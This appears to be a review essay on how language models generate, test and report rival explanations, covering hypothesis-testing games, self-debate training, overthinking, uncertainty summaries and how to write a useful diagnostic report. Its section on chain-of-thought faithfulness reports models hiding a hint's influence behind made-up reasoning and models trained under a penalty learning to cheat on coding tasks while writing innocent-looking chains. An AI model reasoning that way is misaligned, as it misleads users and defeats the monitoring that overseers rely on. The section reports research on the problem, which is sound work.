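In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was "any three increasing numbers". Someone who suspects "going up by two" and tests only triples that fit that guess, such as 8, 10, 12, will always be told that they fit the rule. Only six people got the rule right the first time they announced one. On average, they had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong.

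Jhaveri and colleagues made this into a game for language models. The model sees a triple such as −9, 55, −71, which fits several rules: all the numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed, or at least one is a multiple of three. One of these is the hidden rule. The model states a guess, proposes a triple, learns whether it fits the hidden rule, and repeats this for 45 rounds. It solves the game if any of its guesses is right, even if it later drops that guess. A second language model turned each guess into a small program that checked the next triple. The test counted as confirming if the program accepted the triple and disconfirming if it didn't.

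The researchers count eleven models, but they count three Qwen3 models twice, once answering directly and once in "thinking mode", where the model writes a chain of thought first. Comparing the two modes of each model shows what thinking adds.

| Model | Solved, direct | Disconfirming tests per confirming test, direct | Solved, thinking | Disconfirming tests per confirming test, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
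| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |

Thinking mode solved more games even though a smaller share of its tests were disconfirming, so something else must explain the improvement, perhaps better guesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most games of any model, 73 percent, and ran 0.66 disconfirming tests per confirming one. GPT-4o solved 11 percent, and in all of those games its first guess, made before any tests, was correct.

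Within each mode, models that ran more disconfirming tests tended to solve more games. The relationship was weaker within individual models. In thinking mode, the two smallest Qwen3 models ran a slightly lower share of disconfirming tests in games they solved than in games they failed.

### Two prompts borrowed from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that had helped people with Wason's task. One of them, "Think in opposites", is to pick one feature of the example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature, and test that triple. If the example is 12, −36, −36 and the guess is "the last two numbers are equal", the model might test 2, 4, 6. If that triple also fits the rule, the last two numbers don't have to be equal.

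With the "dual goal" prompt, the model has to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED. The MED triples are those that break the hidden rule, so a negative result becomes an example of the second rule.

In thinking mode, average success rose from 42 percent to 55 percent with the "think in opposites" prompt and 57 percent with the dual-goal prompt. The paper's headline figure of 56 percent is the average of these two results. Without thinking, average success rose from 19 percent to 25 percent with "think in opposites" but fell to 13 percent with the dual goal. Over all eleven entries, the average rose from 32 percent to 41 percent with "think in opposites" and 37 percent with the dual goal, so the prompts help less than the headline figure suggests.

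Neither prompt asks for a rival explanation. The MED rule is only the negation of the DAX rule, and a model can test opposites all day with one hypothesis in play at a time. Still, the first prompt is easy to adapt to an ordinary question. For the fall in sales, it might read:

> Pick one feature of your explanation. Find a branch where that feature is missing or reversed, and check whether sales fell there too.

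### When a confirming test can refute

In 1987, the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out a flaw in counting disconfirming tests. A test that fits the current guess can still refute it if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess.

| Guess | Hidden rule | A test that fits the guess | A test that breaks the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd | At least one odd | 3, 5, 7: yes, as expected | 2, 3, 4: yes, so the guess is wrong |
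| At least one odd | All odd | 2, 3, 4: no, so the guess is wrong | 2, 4, 6: no, as expected |

In the second row, someone who ran only disconfirming tests would never find the mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection and keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad. But their test set also includes narrow rules, such as "all end with 1" and "all cube numbers". The ratio is therefore a rougher guide than expected information gain, and there is no reason to maximize it.

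One of their control experiments supports this. They gave three Qwen3 models a list of twelve rules that all fitted the starting triple, told them each was equally likely, and allowed five guesses and four tests. "Think in opposites" more than doubled the 14B model's ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests, from 0.87 to 1.91, but the model solved 79 percent of the games either way. The 32B model's ratio also doubled, and its success rate rose only from 77 to 79 percent.

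The list itself seems to have mattered more. The 8B model solved 69 percent of these games without the special prompt, compared with 21 percent when it had to think of the rules itself. This comparison overstates the list's benefit, since five different guesses from a list of twelve rules would include the right one 42 percent of the time without any tests. Even so, it suggests that much of the difficulty is coming up with the right hypothesis, which an instruction about testing doesn't directly address.

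### Training on the prompted tests

Prompts only work if somebody writes them, so the researchers tried to train the habit into the model.

1. A "teacher" model plays the number game with the "think in opposites" prompt in view.
2. The researchers save each test it chooses, along with the reasoning before the choice and the history of the game so far.
3. They replace the special prompt with the ordinary instructions.
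4. They train a "student" model to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and choice.

This produced 72,000 examples from 1,600 games, many of which the teacher never solved. The student imitates the teacher's choice of tests but not its guesses, and the training uses no reward. The teacher can be a larger model or the student itself. When the student is its own teacher, it learns to do unprompted what it already does when prompted.

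The researchers tested the students on new number rules and on the Blicket test. Their version had four or eight objects, two or three blickets, and a third possible rule under which exactly one blicket must be on the machine.

| Model, in thinking mode | Number rules solved | Blicket games solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 21% | 32% |
| 8B, untrained, with the prompt | 36% | 40% |
| 8B, trained on its own prompted tests | 35% | 34% |
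| 8B, trained on the 32B model's prompted tests | 59% | 38% |
| 32B, untrained | 41% | 57% |
| 32B, untrained, with the prompt | 61% | 86% |
| 32B, trained on its own prompted tests | 64% | 77% |

On number rules, training worked about as well as the prompt. On the Blicket test, only the 32B model improved by more than chance could explain, and it gained less from training than from the prompt. With the prompt added, the trained 32B model solved 85 percent, no better than the untrained model with the same prompt. Training is therefore most useful when nobody will think to write such a prompt, as with most everyday questions.

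The skill can be narrow. The 8B model that learned from the 32B model nearly tripled its success rate on number rules, but it gained only six points on the Blicket test, which could be luck. More than half of its gain on number rules came from imitating a stronger model, since copying the 32B model's tests under the ordinary prompt already raised its success rate to 44 percent.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tested the models on competition mathematics problems, telling them when an answer was wrong and letting them try again, up to five times. The untrained 8B model eventually solved 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 (33 percent), and the trained one solved 18 (60 percent). On a harder set, the untrained model solved 30 percent and the trained one 40 percent. The 32B model improved from 73 to 80 percent on AIME 2025 and from 52 to 54 percent on the harder set, but neither gain was statistically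 significant.

It is surprising that a game about number triples helps with competition mathematics. But the models did not have to doubt their answers on their own, because someone prompted them each time. There was also no comparison with an 8B model trained on ordinary, unprompted test choices, so some of the gain may come from practice with long exchanges and feedback rather than from learning to look for counterexamples.

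### Voices in the chain of thought

Models trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems often write as if several people were talking. They ask and answer questions, object ("Wait, that can't be right"), and propose alternatives. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this internal conversation is a large part of why such models reason well.

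Researchers collected chains of thought from six models on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and following instructions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each chain and counted four behaviours: questions with answers, perspective shifts, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliations. It counted a perspective shift whenever the text moved to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach.

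The most useful comparisons are between models with a common origin. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was 21 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to shift perspective repeatedly on the same problem, after adjustment for text length. The gap between QwQ and its ordinary counterpart from Alibaba was 38 points. Gemini's counts of perspective shifts agreed fairly well with a human reader's (0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

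To test whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 while it was writing. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity down into thousands of separate features. One feature was active on words like "Oh!" that express surprise or realization in conversation. The model played Countdown, an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. Strengthening randomly chosen features helped much less.

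The strengthened model shifted perspective about one more time per puzzle and checked its results against the target nearly six more times. It also backtracked and set intermediate goals more often. In a statistical model, these habits accounted for only about a fifth of the gain in accuracy, and the rest is unexplained.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers and correct formatting. Questions and conflicts became more common in its reasoning, though neither was rewarded. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 of 250, then declined as the model reached answers more directly. Reconciliation barely increased, so the model considered competing approaches without combining them.

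In a further comparison, the models first learned to imitate 500 worked Countdown solutions. One group trained on dialogues between two to four characters with different personalities, and the other on monologues that solved the same puzzles. Both groups then went through the same reinforcement learning. At step 40, the dialogue-trained Qwen model got about 38 percent right and the monologue-trained one 28 percent. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures at step 150 were 40 and 18 percent.

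The dialogues may have helped because they showed failed attempts, not because they had several voices. In the paper's sample dialogue, the characters try something, notice that it gives 20 instead of 32, and start again, while the sample monologue goes straight to the solution and then verifies it. A monologue that included failed attempts would have been a fairer comparison. The advantage for Qwen was also in how quickly it learned, since a model given no worked solutions eventually caught up.

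### Do the voices hold different causal models?

Countdown can't be used to answer this, because nobody in the game disagrees about how arithmetic works. A "new perspective" there is another combination of numbers to try. The paper's other examples are mostly corrections. In a chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 writes that a molecule is "cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene". While rewriting a sentence, it writes that "deep-seated" wasn't in the original. Gemini found five perspectives in the first chain and seven in the second, each with its own personality and expertise. Both corrections are useful, but a single careful writer could make them.

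Kim and colleagues tested whether Gemini can recognise separate voices by giving it transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the real numbers. When a debate had two speakers, it assigned 82 percent of the words to the right one. Gemini can therefore tell speakers apart when there are several. But the test included no texts by one person arguing with themselves, so it doesn't show that a chain of thought contains several speakers.

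Even a judge that identified every voice in a reasoning chain correctly would not be measuring how many causal models the chain contains. A chain about the Blicket machine might read: "It must be B. Wait, what about A? No, A did nothing alone. So B is the active one." A judge could correctly count a question, a perspective shift, a conflict and a reconciliation. But the chain contains only one causal model, because it never considers that A and B might both be needed. A plain list of two explanations with different predictions, on the other hand, contains two causal models and hardly any conversation.

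A language model could better judge how many causal models a text contains if it wrote each voice's claim as a program, and a computer then counted how many of the programs make different predictions. In the number game, where the judge also wrote programs, a human check matched their verdicts in 197 of 200 cases. Where no program is possible, the judge could at least note what each voice predicts about a branch that nobody has checked. This would establish how many causal models the text contains, but not whether the model used them to reach its answer. Testing that takes an intervention like the one by Tsvilodub and colleagues, who inserted a different belief and checked whether the recommendation changed.

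### Practice at debating itself

Debate between copies of a model often adds little, and a theorem by Choi and colleagues explains why it should add nothing if the copies only count each other's answers. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to judge the arguments instead.

1. The model answers a mathematics problem eight times.
2. The software picks two of the answers. In the version that worked best, these come from the most common final answer and the second most common, in random order.
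3. The model sees one as its own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. It has to list where they conflict, find the faulty steps, and keep or change its answer.
4. Training rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, in both the first round and the second.

Their theory keeps that theorem's urn, to which an agent adds a ball for each answer it reads, but lets the agent add a few more according to its own judgment of the arguments. Suppose three of its five balls are right, it reads five answers that are each right 60 percent of the time, and it then adds two balls of its own. If its judgment is right 80 percent of the time, its expected belief in the right answer is

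(3 + 3 + 1.6) / (5 + 5 + 2) ≈ 0.63,

compared with 0.6 before. If its judgment is right only 60 percent of the time, the belief stays at 0.6. Later rounds add less because the urn is fuller. The proof assumes that training improves the agent's judgment, so only experiments can show whether it does.

The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests for five copies of a model, first when they only vote and then after one round of debate. The ordinary models were trained with standard reinforcement learning on the same problems.

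| Model | Ordinary, vote | Ordinary, debate | Self-debate training, vote | Self-debate training, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Debate barely improved the two larger models' accuracy before this training, but raised it by 3.5 to 4.9 points afterward. Extra computing time doesn't explain the difference, because a 4B model with a smaller training budget than the ordinary 4B model still reached 55.8 percent after debate. Prompts couldn't replace the training either, since debate lowered accuracy when copies of the ordinary 4B model were told to reflect or verify.

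With a larger vote, over up to 32 separate answers per problem, the self-debate-trained 8B model did better still, scoring 65.0 percent without any debate. This takes more answers than five agents write in two rounds, but the answers can be generated in parallel.

Most of the benefit was also limited to mathematics. On four tests of common sense, medicine and people's preferences, debate changed the trained 4B model's average by only 0.2 points, though its votes were somewhat better than the ordinary model's. When the models summarized news articles, each round of debate made the summaries match the reference versions less closely.

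For causal questions, the pairing rule is attractive because it makes the model compare its two most common answers. For the fall in sales, these might be the price rise and the competitor. But the rule would leave out a third explanation that the model rarely gives. Two answers can also conflict because one contains an arithmetic slip, which is probably the usual case in mathematics. Learning to find the slip is valuable, but it is different from learning which observation would distinguish between two sound explanations.

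### The cost of switching too often

Questioning an explanation takes text, and a model that does it constantly may never work any explanation through. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) called this "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, which examined two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on hard mathematics and science questions. Wrong answers contained about five times as many changes of approach as right ones and were over three times as long. In one case, QwQ started on a workable approach within 411 tokens, dropped it, tried 24 others, and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens.

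This doesn't prove that switching causes errors, because hard problems lead to both more switching and more mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers asked two other models whether each abandoned approach could have led to the known right answer. The models judged that over 70 percent of wrong responses contained at least one approach that could. But in a check, they wrongly approved about 18 percent of bad approaches. If these errors were independent, a response with six bad approaches would have about a 70 percent chance of having at least one approved. The true share of wrong responses that abandoned a workable approach could therefore be much lower.

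Their intervention is better evidence. It cut the odds of words such as "alternatively" about twentyfold for the first 600 tokens of each new approach. QwQ's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 38.3 to 44.1 percent. DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than half as many switching words as before, but its accuracy rose only from 73.8 to 74.8 percent, so switching had barely lowered the stronger model's accuracy. Prompting R1 to finish every idea lowered its score slightly.

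*SmartSwitch* (2025) blames switching approaches too hastily rather than switching itself, since a model has to be able to leave an approach that isn't working. Models can also fail by repeating earlier reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews studies in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and one in which DeepSeek-R1 kept returning to versions of the problem it had already explored. Ambiguous questions may be especially risky. On tasks about what other people believe, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that ambiguity led to unfocused searches and harmful self-corrections, and that limiting the length of the reasoning helped.

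These results seem to contradict the Countdown experiment, where more surprise and more changes of direction doubled accuracy, but the tasks differ. A Countdown attempt takes one line to try and check, so trying many is a good strategy. An approach to a competition problem may need a page of work before it shows any result, so abandoning it after a paragraph wastes the work already done.

*SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the newest method, tries to discourage only the bad switches between approaches. It finds the points where a model changes approach, either from phrases such as "another way" or from a jump in the model's uncertainty about the next word. From each point, it makes the model continue its earlier approach to the end by blocking words such as "wait" and "but". If this reaches the right answer, the method trains the model to prefer the continuation to the original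 switch. After this training, four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters used 19 to 35 percent fewer tokens on average and gained 1.9 to 4.0 points in accuracy. All four also improved at programming, although the training used only mathematics.

Peng and colleagues want the model to remain free to leave a bad approach, but they discard every approach that fails to reach the answer, so the training contains no examples of a switch that was right. More importantly, their method treats anything the model considers after a workable idea as waste, which is sensible in mathematics, where one valid solution is enough. With the Blicket machine, "B does it" is a workable idea that explains every trial so far, and a model that learned to stop there would never check what happens with B alone. A training method that improves mathematics scores could therefore make causal judgments worse, although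 nobody has tested this.

A model comparing rival explanations should probably switch to another after it has derived a prediction from the current one that another would contradict. If its chain of thought only mentions the competitor, the price rise and the weather in three sentences, it has produced nothing to check. It could instead work out what the price rise implies for branches that kept the old prices, and then move on to the next explanation.

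It may be easier still to keep the competing explanations in separate chains. When Wang and colleagues combined their penalty with a vote over 16 chains, QwQ's score on AIME 2024 rose from 44.6 to 53.9 percent, a bigger gain than the penalty gave a single chain. The share of problems that at least one of the 16 chains solved also rose, from 62.7 to 74.0 percent, so making each chain more persistent did not narrow the set of chains. A model could likewise follow each explanation of the fall in sales in its own chain, without interruption, and compare the predictions after all the chains are complete.

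## Reporting the disagreement to the reader

A language model can weigh several explanations well and still report only the winning one. Voting discards the other explanations, and in debates the minority view often disappears before anyone writes a report. How much of the disagreement a reader needs depends on what they have to decide. This is easiest to see when someone has to act within minutes.

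### A good report and a poor one

At 2:05 p.m., about a third of the payments at an online shop start to fail. At 2:00, a new version of the payment software went live on eight of the shop's ten servers. A backup of the database, which all ten servers share, started at the same time. The only engineer on call asks a chatbot what is wrong. A poor report might read:

> The new software may have caused the payment failures, as it went live shortly before they began. The database backup, network trouble, heavy traffic or the payment provider may also have contributed. We recommend a thorough investigation.

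None of this is false, but the engineer learns almost nothing from it. The five causes get no weights, the only evidence fits the backup as well as the new software, and the advice applies to any fault. A better report is not much longer:

> The new software is the most likely cause (60 percent). The main alternative is that the backup is slowing down the database (30 percent). The other 10 percent is for causes not listed here. The new software and the backup both started at 2:00, so the timing doesn't favour either. Earlier backups caused no trouble, which favours the new software. Product search has also slowed down, which favours the backup, because search uses the database but not the payment software. The first step is to compare the two servers that still run the old version with the other eight (1 minute). If only the eight are failing, that points to the new software, and the next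 step is to reinstall the old version (10 minutes). If all ten are failing, the next step is to stop the backup (2 minutes).

This report contains the remaining explanations, a weight for each, the evidence that separates them, what each implies the reader should do, and the observation that would decide between them. It includes the actions because the most likely explanation isn't always the one to act on first. Leaving aside the 10 percent, the odds are 2 to 1 for the new software. If the engineer reinstalls the old version and then, if necessary, stops the backup, the repair takes 10 minutes with a probability of 2/3 and 12 minutes otherwise, or 10.7 on average. Stopping the backup first takes 8.7 minutes on average, and comparing the servers first takes 8.3. Reinstalling first is therefore the slowest of the three, but an engineer who had been told only that the new software was the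 cause would have chosen it.

The better report also makes a missing explanation easier to spot. Suppose the new software is overloading the database. That would explain the slow search, and it would make payments fail on the two old servers too, so the recommended check would wrongly point to the backup. A colleague who reads the predictions can notice this and add the third explanation, but the poor report contains no predictions to check.

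### Can a model describe its own answers?

The weights in such a report could come from the model's own answer distribution. If the model blames the new software in 30 of 50 attempts and the backup in 15, it could at least tell the reader so. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, tested whether models can summarize their own answer distributions. For example, they wanted a model asked for the main city of France to write that it is 75 percent sure of Paris but that it could also be Toulouse or Marseille, if those are the answers it gives when asked repeatedly.

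Their test measures whether a summary carries the same information as 50 sampled answers. It works like a fill-in-the-blank exercise.

1. Ask the model the question 50 times and save the answers. Also get the summary that is to be tested.
2. Ask the question again and blank out one word of the new answer.
3. Have a second language model, the judge, guess the missing word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers.
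4. Measure how far apart the judge's two sets of probabilities are.
5. Repeat this for every word, except very common ones such as "the", in 50 new answers to each of 1,000 questions per question set, and average the distances.

A lower score is better. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, the judge's guesses match for every blank if and only if the summary is as useful as the 50 answers for predicting the model's next answer.

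In one example, the question is who was Australia's first prime minister, and the blank follows the name "Edmund". After reading the summary, the judge gives "Barton" 0.70 and "Deakin" 0.28. After reading the 50 answers, it gives them 0.78 and 0.18. The summary therefore makes Deakin seem somewhat more likely than the model's answers do. (The real Deakin was called Alfred and was the second prime minister. The test doesn't penalise this mistake, because it compares the summary with the model's answers and not with the facts.)

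Kirchhof and colleagues checked the test by having Gemini 2.0 Flash write good summaries of sampled answers, and then versions with key facts changed. The test scored the good summary higher in 99 percent of pairs. When the worse summary was accurate but left out some possibilities and details, the test scored the good one higher in 93 percent of pairs. A language model asked simply to rate the summaries picked the good one 47 percent of the time, no better than chance. The test also scored summaries that gave percentages higher than ones that only joined the options with "or" in 80 percent of pairs. In a study with 200 questions, it agreed with the majority of five human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.69 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

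The researchers then tested 20 models on general-knowledge questions. The table gives scores for five of them, multiplied by 1,000. The last two are reasoning models, which reasoned before summarizing.

| Model | One ordinary answer | Summary without samples | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
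| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B | 96 | – | 105 | 90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93 | – | 96 | 85 |

A model's summary of all the answers it might give was usually less faithful to those answers than a single ordinary answer was, and reasoning first tended to make the summary worse. The only exceptions were improvements of one or two points in three small models. A single answer is hard to beat partly because it is a perfect summary whenever the model gives the same answer every time. Models often do this, and Qwen2.5 72B did it on half of the questions.

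Fine-tuning didn't help either. Kirchhof and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries. Its scores improved on the training questions but not on new ones, so it had probably memorised the summaries. They trained only this one small model and did not try reinforcement learning with the score as the reward.

But when the researchers sampled 10 or 20 answers and showed them to the model, nearly every model could summarize them well. Qwen2.5 72B did about as well as people doing the same task. Ten samples gave almost all of the benefit, and a summary took 3.7 seconds on average to produce, compared with 1.6 for an ordinary answer. For the payment fault, then, a developer should sample ten diagnoses and have the model summarize them, rather than ask it what else it might have answered.

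### The model's spread and the truth

These results don't necessarily contradict the success of multi-answer reinforcement learning, which taught a model to list several diagnoses with fairly accurate probabilities. That training compares a list with the truth, while Kirchhof and colleagues compared a summary with the model's own spread of answers.

Suppose a model identifies the new software as the cause of a fault in 45 of 50 attempts, and that in past faults where it was this consistent, it was right 60 percent of the time. A faithful description of its answers would give the new software 90 percent, but a calibrated report would give it 60 percent. A model trained to report 60 percent would do well under a proper scoring rule and badly on SelfReflect, which measures how faithfully a report describes the model's answers.

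Kirchhof and colleagues' data show that a method can do better on one target and worse on the other. Single ordinary answers contained the true answer 71 percent of the time. Summaries written after reasoning contained it 74 percent of the time, although they were less faithful to the model's answers. (They were also longer, which gives them more chances to mention the truth.) Summaries of samples contained it most often, at 76 percent.

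The engineer needs the calibrated number, because the repair depends on what is wrong with the servers, not on what the model tends to write. The spread is still worth reporting as a warning. If the model gives the new software as the cause in one attempt and the backup in the next, a reader who sees only one attempt will trust it too much. Kirchhof and colleagues hope that larger models' answer distributions will come to match the facts better, which would make the two targets agree. That seems doubtful for causal questions, since how often people write about an explanation can differ a lot from how often it is true.

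SelfReflect also compares words rather than causal models, so, as with voting, someone would first have to merge the sampled diagnoses that make the same predictions.

### Whether the chain of thought shows what produced the answer

A reader who wonders where the 60 percent came from might look at the chain of thought. It will contain plausible considerations, but they may not be the ones that determined the answer. Researchers call a chain faithful if it correctly describes what led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and splits faithfulness into several requirements. The steps have to affect the answer, and the chain has to include every important factor. The paper adds that the steps should be logically sound, though a model that reasons badly can still describe its reasoning faithfully.

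In the usual experiment, researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and examine the cases where the model adopts it. In one 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Otherwise, the models typically argued for the hinted answer in their chain of thought as if they had worked it out. In another case, researchers gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. They traced the model's internal activity and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, making up an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4.

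Chains can also be unfaithful when nobody plants a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory yes-or-no questions and supported it with a different argument each time. Models that write long chains before answering did this less often than others, but still did it sometimes. A chain can also leave out a shortcut the model used. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, part of its internal activity estimated the sum, but it explained the result as column addition with a carried digit.

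On the other side, Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such reasoning training. But *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that they used only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people, on a single test. The large gap between R1's two figures (39 and 59 percent) suggests that the rate depends heavily on the hints. Some researchers also argue that such tests exaggerate the problem.

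A stronger argument is that on hard problems a model needs the chain to reach the answer, so the chain has to contain some of the reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI found that chains of thought revealed when models were cheating on programming tasks during training. But when the researchers penalised the models for writing about cheating, the models learned to cheat while writing harmless-looking chains. Barez and colleagues accept that chains are useful for this kind of monitoring. They object to treating chains as explanations without further checks, which they think is common. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 22 percent relied on the chain as a true account of the model's reasoning. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

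Diagnosing a fault takes several steps, so the chain probably contributes to the answer. It is more likely to fail by leaving out something that influenced the answer. If the engineer writes "I think the new software broke payments", the model may raise its weight on the new software and then cite the history of the backups as the reason. One can test for this by asking again in a fresh conversation, with the same evidence but the opposite suspicion. If the weight on the new software drops from 60 to 30 percent, the engineer's suspicion strongly affected the weight, whatever reasons the chain gives.

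This is another reason to put checkable facts in the report. The reader can check whether the two old servers are working, regardless of why the model mentioned them. Barez and colleagues describe the same benefit in medicine, where a textbook argument can help a doctor verify a diagnosis that the model reached in a different way. They also warn that it can make the doctor trust the model too much.

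### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how their models should behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, and gives each rule's level of authority. "Assume an objective point of view" and "Do not lie" are at the user level. "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, the lowest level, so it is a default that the user or the company running the chatbot can change.

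As a rule of thumb, under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. When a topic has several perspectives, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. OpenAI last announced changes to the spec on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, that update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on false premises covers the engineer's mistaken suspicion.

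In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic wants Claude to have calibrated uncertainty and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should offer balanced information where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, but should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Anthropic explicitly rules out false balance. It also wants the reasoning Claude writes before an answer to reflect what drives its behaviour, a property that was missing in an older Claude model in the hint experiments.

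Both documents describe aims. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says the Spec is partly a target and does not claim that its models already follow it perfectly. It has also built tests of how well they follow it, which Guo and Wolfe describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026).

The rules on competing views suit political and moral questions better than causal ones. People who disagree about a tax may want different things, so a fair summary of each side may be all a chatbot should offer. But the new-software and backup explanations make different predictions about two servers, and a model that described both fairly without mentioning the servers would leave out the most useful part.

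### When weak explanations get equal space

False balance means presenting a weak explanation as if it were about as well supported as a strong one. Prompting a model for alternatives encourages this. When Qwen2.5 72B reasoned about what it might answer and then summarized, it listed several options for two-thirds of the questions on which its sampled answers all agreed, because it had been prompted for alternatives.

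The size of this harm depends on how one-sided the evidence is. The table gives the expected Brier score (on Brier's original scale, where lower is better) for three ways of reporting three explanations.

| True probabilities | Accurate weights | Equal weights | Only the first explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 95%, 4%, 1% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

In the first row, leaving out the alternatives is worse than giving all three explanations equal weight. In the second row, leaving them out does almost no harm, and equal weights are far worse. A model trained to always present three explanations would therefore do real harm on easy questions.

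Stating the right weights may not be enough to prevent false balance. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts largely agreed and issues on which they were split. Giving an explanation a weight of 4 percent and then a full paragraph of supporting argument could have the same effect, so a single line is safer.

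A few unlikely explanations deserve that line because they affect what the reader should do. If there is a 1 percent chance that an intruder altered the payment software, the engineer should copy the logs before reinstalling anything, since reinstalling could erase the evidence. An equally unlikely explanation that wouldn't change what the engineer does could be left out.

Admitting doubt can reduce readers' trust, but the effect depends on the kind of doubt and how it is worded. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported experiments in which people read figures, such as unemployment statistics, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. A review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice from the same year found that error ranges and probabilities had neutral or positive effects on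 readers, whereas reports that scientists disagreed usually had negative ones. These findings are a reason to write "60 percent the new software, 30 percent the backup" instead of "experts are divided", although most of this research concerned science news, not chatbot advice.

Lower trust can also be an improvement. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of the wrong answers, though they still followed some. People can't tell from a vague warning which answers to doubt, but the engineer who knows about the two old servers can find out in a minute.

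## Testing whether the judgments are better

A report that lists explanations, weights and a check may be no more accurate than a one-line diagnosis, even if it looks more careful. Testing this requires comparing it with simpler ways of using the same language model on questions with known answers. Several recent benchmarks do part of this, but none compares a model that weighs rival explanations with the same model using only one.

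### A comparison a reader could run

Each question gives the model evidence and asks for the cause and the probability of one further observation. The evaluator knows how that observation turned out, but the model doesn't. For the payment fault, the model has to say what broke the payments and how likely it is that the two servers with the old software are failing too. The test compares four ways of answering.

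1. The model gives a single answer, with its confidence in the cause and a probability for the observation.
2. The model does the same in several separate chains. The most common cause wins, and the evaluator averages the probabilities.
3. In one response, the model lists explanations that predict different things, gives each a weight, includes "none of these", and proposes a check.
4. The same model, after training such as multi-answer RLCR, responds to the prompt for rival explanations.

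For the single answer, one can use a prompt from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025). It instructs the model to reason, make its best guess and state the probability p that the guess is right. The score is −(1 − p)² for a right answer and −1 − p² for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward minus 1, so it gives the model the same incentives as RLCR.

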